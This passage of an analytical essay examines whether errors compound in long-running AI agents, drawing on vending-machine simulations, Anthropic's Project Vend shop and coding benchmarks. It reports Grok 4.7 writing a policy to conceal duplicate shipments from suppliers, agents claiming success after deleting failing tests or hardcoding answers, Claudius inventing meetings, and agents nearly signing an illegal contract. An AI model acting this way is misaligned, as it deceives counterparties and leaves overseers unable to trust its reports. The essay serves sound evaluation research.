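| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
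| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |

Across all nine models, the correlation between the two dates was 0.167, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing length alone can't explain the decline.

The correlation is weak support for this, because excluding one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, raises it to 0.81 across the other eight. Even the higher correlation would not show that a full context causes breakdowns. Both dates depend on how many messages a model uses per simulated day, so they could be correlated for that reason alone.

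The timing is better evidence that full contexts didn't cause the failures. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context was full, and Haiku stopped 24 days before its context was full. Context length may still have played some part, since GPT-4o mini did worse with a 60,000-token context than with one of 30,000 or 10,000.

The contents of a full context also keep changing as new messages push out old ones. An agent can therefore lose a supplier's terms, or fill its context with its own complaints, while the length stays the same. So the experiment makes length unlikely to be the only cause, but it doesn't show how much the agent's own errors contributed.

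### A simulated year with newer models

Andon Labs, where Backlund and Petersson work, has since replaced its test with a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*. A run lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders. Its score is its final bank balance.

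GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515. In the original test, every model used its tools less over time, and on average each stopped selling before the end. Andon Labs reports that the best models in the new version use their tools at a steady rate all year.

Scores from the two versions aren't comparable because the rules, tools and scoring all changed. Within the new version, where the models all run the same business, some newer models still score far higher than their predecessors. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists an average of $35 for Grok 4.3 and $10,537 for Grok 4.7. But newer models don't always do better. Claude Opus 5.5 earned $9,235, compared with $11,182 for Opus 5, although Opus 5's results vary enough that chance may explain part of the gap.

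Andon Labs notes that the newer models still misremember prices all the time. It therefore counts a false price as a lie only if the model had the right price in its context or clearly made the number up. Evidently an agent can make frequent factual errors for a year and still earn money. A wrong price may spoil one negotiation and then have no further effect.

A high balance can also hide bad conduct. Grok 4.7 sometimes received the same shipment twice, and it wrote a policy in its notes to conceal this from suppliers. Such a note can affect many later decisions, just as a wrong rule in memory can, but following this one raises the score.

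### Twenty machines and a set of fixed rules

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) expanded the business to 20 machines that share a warehouse. Each agent started with 40,000 yuan and had 180 simulated days. It had to order goods about three days ahead and pay 35 yuan for each visit to restock a machine. The paper compared five models, each run three times, with a program that follows fixed stock-control rules.

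| Manager | Average final assets (yuan) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 |
| Fixed rules | 210,970 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 |

All 15 runs made a profit, so there were no collapses like those in the original Vending-Bench. But only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the fixed rules, which it did in all three of its runs.

In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly late in the simulation than early on. Accumulating errors could explain this, but Shi and colleagues warn that outside conditions and the state of the inventory had also changed. DeepSeek's agents, for example, earned more gross profit in the later period but lost most of the gain to higher storage and restocking costs.

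In one Kimi K3 run, the agent repeated the same ordering mistake, and its storage costs added up because the unsold stock remained. Between days 136 and 169, it ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times, including some that did not sell at all in that period. It already had 2,158 units of one of these unsold products in the warehouse when it ordered another 80. At 0.03 yuan per unit per day, storing those 2,158 units cost about 65 yuan a day.

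An agent can also correct a mistake and then repeat it. On day 163, a GLM-5.3-Flash agent made four requests for four units each of a product when the warehouse had only three left. After the software rejected them, the agent sent the three units to one machine. Five days later it made the same four requests and repaired them in the same way. Both repairs would count as successes in a recovery rate, although the agent had not changed the plan that caused the errors. Shi and colleagues chose these episodes as illustrations and don't claim to know how common they are.

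### A real shop

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the company chat, while people did the physical work. It kept notes because the full history would not fit in its context.

The shop lost money, most of all on metal cubes that Claudius sold for less than it had paid. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting a staff discount, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The correction may have dropped out of its context, or Claudius may have agreed when the next customer asked for a discount. Anthropic suspects that training for helpfulness made Claudius too willing to agree to requests. If so, each new request could have led to the same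 mistake without any influence from earlier errors.

On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with a woman at Andon Labs who didn't exist. After an employee corrected it, Claudius said that it had signed its contract in person, at the home address of the family in The Simpsons. The next morning it said it would wear a blue blazer and a red tie to deliver products. When employees pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes, it sent alarmed emails to Anthropic's security staff.

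Claudius returned to normal after recording a meeting with security that never happened. According to its notes, someone at the meeting said Claudius had been made to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. Its false claims had multiplied for about a day before they stopped. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or why it ended.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic switched Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave it a customer database, better web search and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic also prompted Claudius to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, and considers this instruction one of the most effective changes.

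Anthropic made these changes over the same months, so it's impossible to tell how much each one contributed. The task also became easier in one way, because employees grew tired of pressing for discounts.

Adding a manager helped little. Anthropic gave a second agent the role of chief executive, partly to stop the discounts. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the manager tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The manager was a poor check on Claudius because it ran on the same model and shared many of the same blind spots.

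The two agents also sometimes exchanged messages all night, congratulating each other in ever grander terms until they were writing about "eternal transcendence". Each message presumably encouraged a more extravagant reply. The escalation was more in tone than in errors, and stricter prompts stopped it.

People remained an important safeguard. Claudius could not buy anything without asking a human. Staff stopped the agents from signing a contract for onions that would have broken US law, and the project's overseers stepped in when Claudius announced that an employee had been elected chief executive. Andon Labs had installed seven such machines in offices by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Agents made the business decisions, but they could ask the company's staff for help with orders and restocking.

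Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that agents in a trial in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Anthropic had invited the journalists to test the system's weaknesses, and they found creative ways to get free goods. These tricks made the task harder, so the trial is weak evidence about errors that build up over time.

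### Code that an agent has to extend

A programming agent builds on code it wrote earlier. Suppose an agent writes a program that reads one file format, and the user then asks for a second, a third and a fourth. If the agent adds each format to the same long function, each one becomes harder to add without breaking something. The early design still passes its tests, so nothing prompts the agent to replace it.

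*SlopCodeBench* (2026) measures this process. It contains 36 problems with a total of 196 checkpoints, at each of which the agent must extend its program. The instructions specify only the program's external behavior, so the agent makes its own design decisions. The benchmark measures structural erosion, which is how much of the program's complexity is concentrated in a few places, and how much of the code is redundant.

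Both measures got worse as the agents continued, and faster than in the histories of a sample of Python projects. Better prompts improved the initial code but did not stop the erosion. The best agent solved 14.8 per cent of the checkpoints, and no agent solved any problem from beginning to end.

The lack of a complete solution doesn't show that errors compounded. An agent with a 14.8 per cent chance of solving each checkpoint would solve five in a row only about once in 14,000 attempts, even if failures were independent. The comparison with the Python projects is more informative, because those programs also grew. But it is an imperfect control, because the sample consists of maintained projects, and people are more likely to abandon a project whose code has become unmanageable.

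Messy code can still behave correctly. To find out whether an agent's own code causes its later failures, researchers could replace it halfway with a clean program that does the same things. If the agent then did better at the next checkpoint than it did with its own code, the difference would come from the code rather than the new requirement.

Agents often leave work partly finished, which matters if someone builds on it. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* for November 2026 lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 with a pass rate of 40.0 per cent on 30 Android programming tasks and an average completion rate of 80.9 per cent. If every passed task counts as fully complete, the failed runs were about two thirds complete on average. The benchmark doesn't test how agents perform when they have to continue from that unfinished code. The tasks behind METR's time horizon are also separate from one another.

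### Machines with many stages

The thing a model builds can also contain a long chain of dependent steps. In *ExeWorldBench*, Peng, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs that build working machines in the 3D software Blender. In some tasks the machine has between 4 and 13 stages, and each has to set off the next, as when a rolling ball knocks over a row of dominoes. Claude Opus 5.5 judges how well each stage moves and whether it triggers the next.

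These stages are parts of a machine, not steps in an agent's work. If each stage works 95 per cent of the time, a machine with 4 stages runs to the end 81 per cent of the time and one with 13 stages 51 per cent. Scores can therefore fall as stages are added because the causal chain is longer and the design problem is harder. Such a fall would not be evidence that the model had reread its mistakes and made more of them, particularly where it wrote the whole program in a single answer.

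The researchers had GPT-6 Astra repair technical errors in other models' benchmark programs without changing the intended machines. Far more of the programs then ran, but their scores for structure and motion improved only modestly. An agent that checked only for error messages would have accepted many machines that didn't work as intended.

### Successful runs and silent failures

Companies also report long programming projects that succeeded. Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads* reports a claim by Google that its Chrome developers used Gemini 4 Argon to separate the browser's core handling of web pages from a folder of about 6 million lines of old code. Google says this took weeks instead of months. It also says Argon increased the amount of code its agents submit by more than 35 per cent, while the number of changes engineers had to withdraw fell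 by nearly a third.

Reorganising a program is easier to check than writing a new one, because the program should behave the same afterwards and can be compared with the old version. Google's claim doesn't include how much engineers tested or corrected the work along the way, so we can't tell from it what the model would have achieved unattended. Google also had reason to choose a favourable example when it launched the model, and companies seldom publicise projects they had to abandon.

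In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy*, the software trainer Jason Gorman (2026) doubts that such runs are reliable at all, arguing that agents which seem to work for days without help often fail silently. An agent reports success on a task it has not completed, sometimes after deleting a failing test or writing the expected answer into the program. It then builds the next task on the faulty result, and the errors compound.

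Gorman's main evidence is mutation testing, in which developers put small faults into a program to see whether its tests detect them. He says this usually reveals a high risk that the code is broken without anyone realising. But the method measures how many faults the tests would miss, and a program with poor tests may still be correct. He also says that a web browser built by agents at Cursor and a C compiler built by agents at Anthropic didn't work, but his post includes no test results for either.

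Other research supports the claim that failures are often silent. Rahman and colleagues found that agents seldom catch their mistakes when nothing is visibly broken. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the fault typically entered 18 per cent of the way through and took another two thirds of the run to produce a visible symptom. Their method favours early faults, because they looked for the earliest one whose effects reached the final failure. They also examined no successful runs.

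Sometimes the software around an agent hides its failure. Wang and colleagues also searched the records of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. In 26 of them, a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. That answer did not show that the run had crashed.

The evidence that silent failures compound is weaker. An undetected fault can spoil everything that depends on it without causing new faults, as the errors planted in stored memory did. Gorman also says there is no corroborated evidence that anyone has achieved reliable autonomy over long runs, and doubts that this kind of technology ever will. The best Vending-Bench 2 results are evidence against such a general claim. The leading models kept trading profitably through a simulated year, and an agent can't raise its balance by claiming success. But simulated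 customers and suppliers follow a designer's rules, and an agent that misprices a drink can change the price the next day, while a fault in a large program may be much harder to find and undo.
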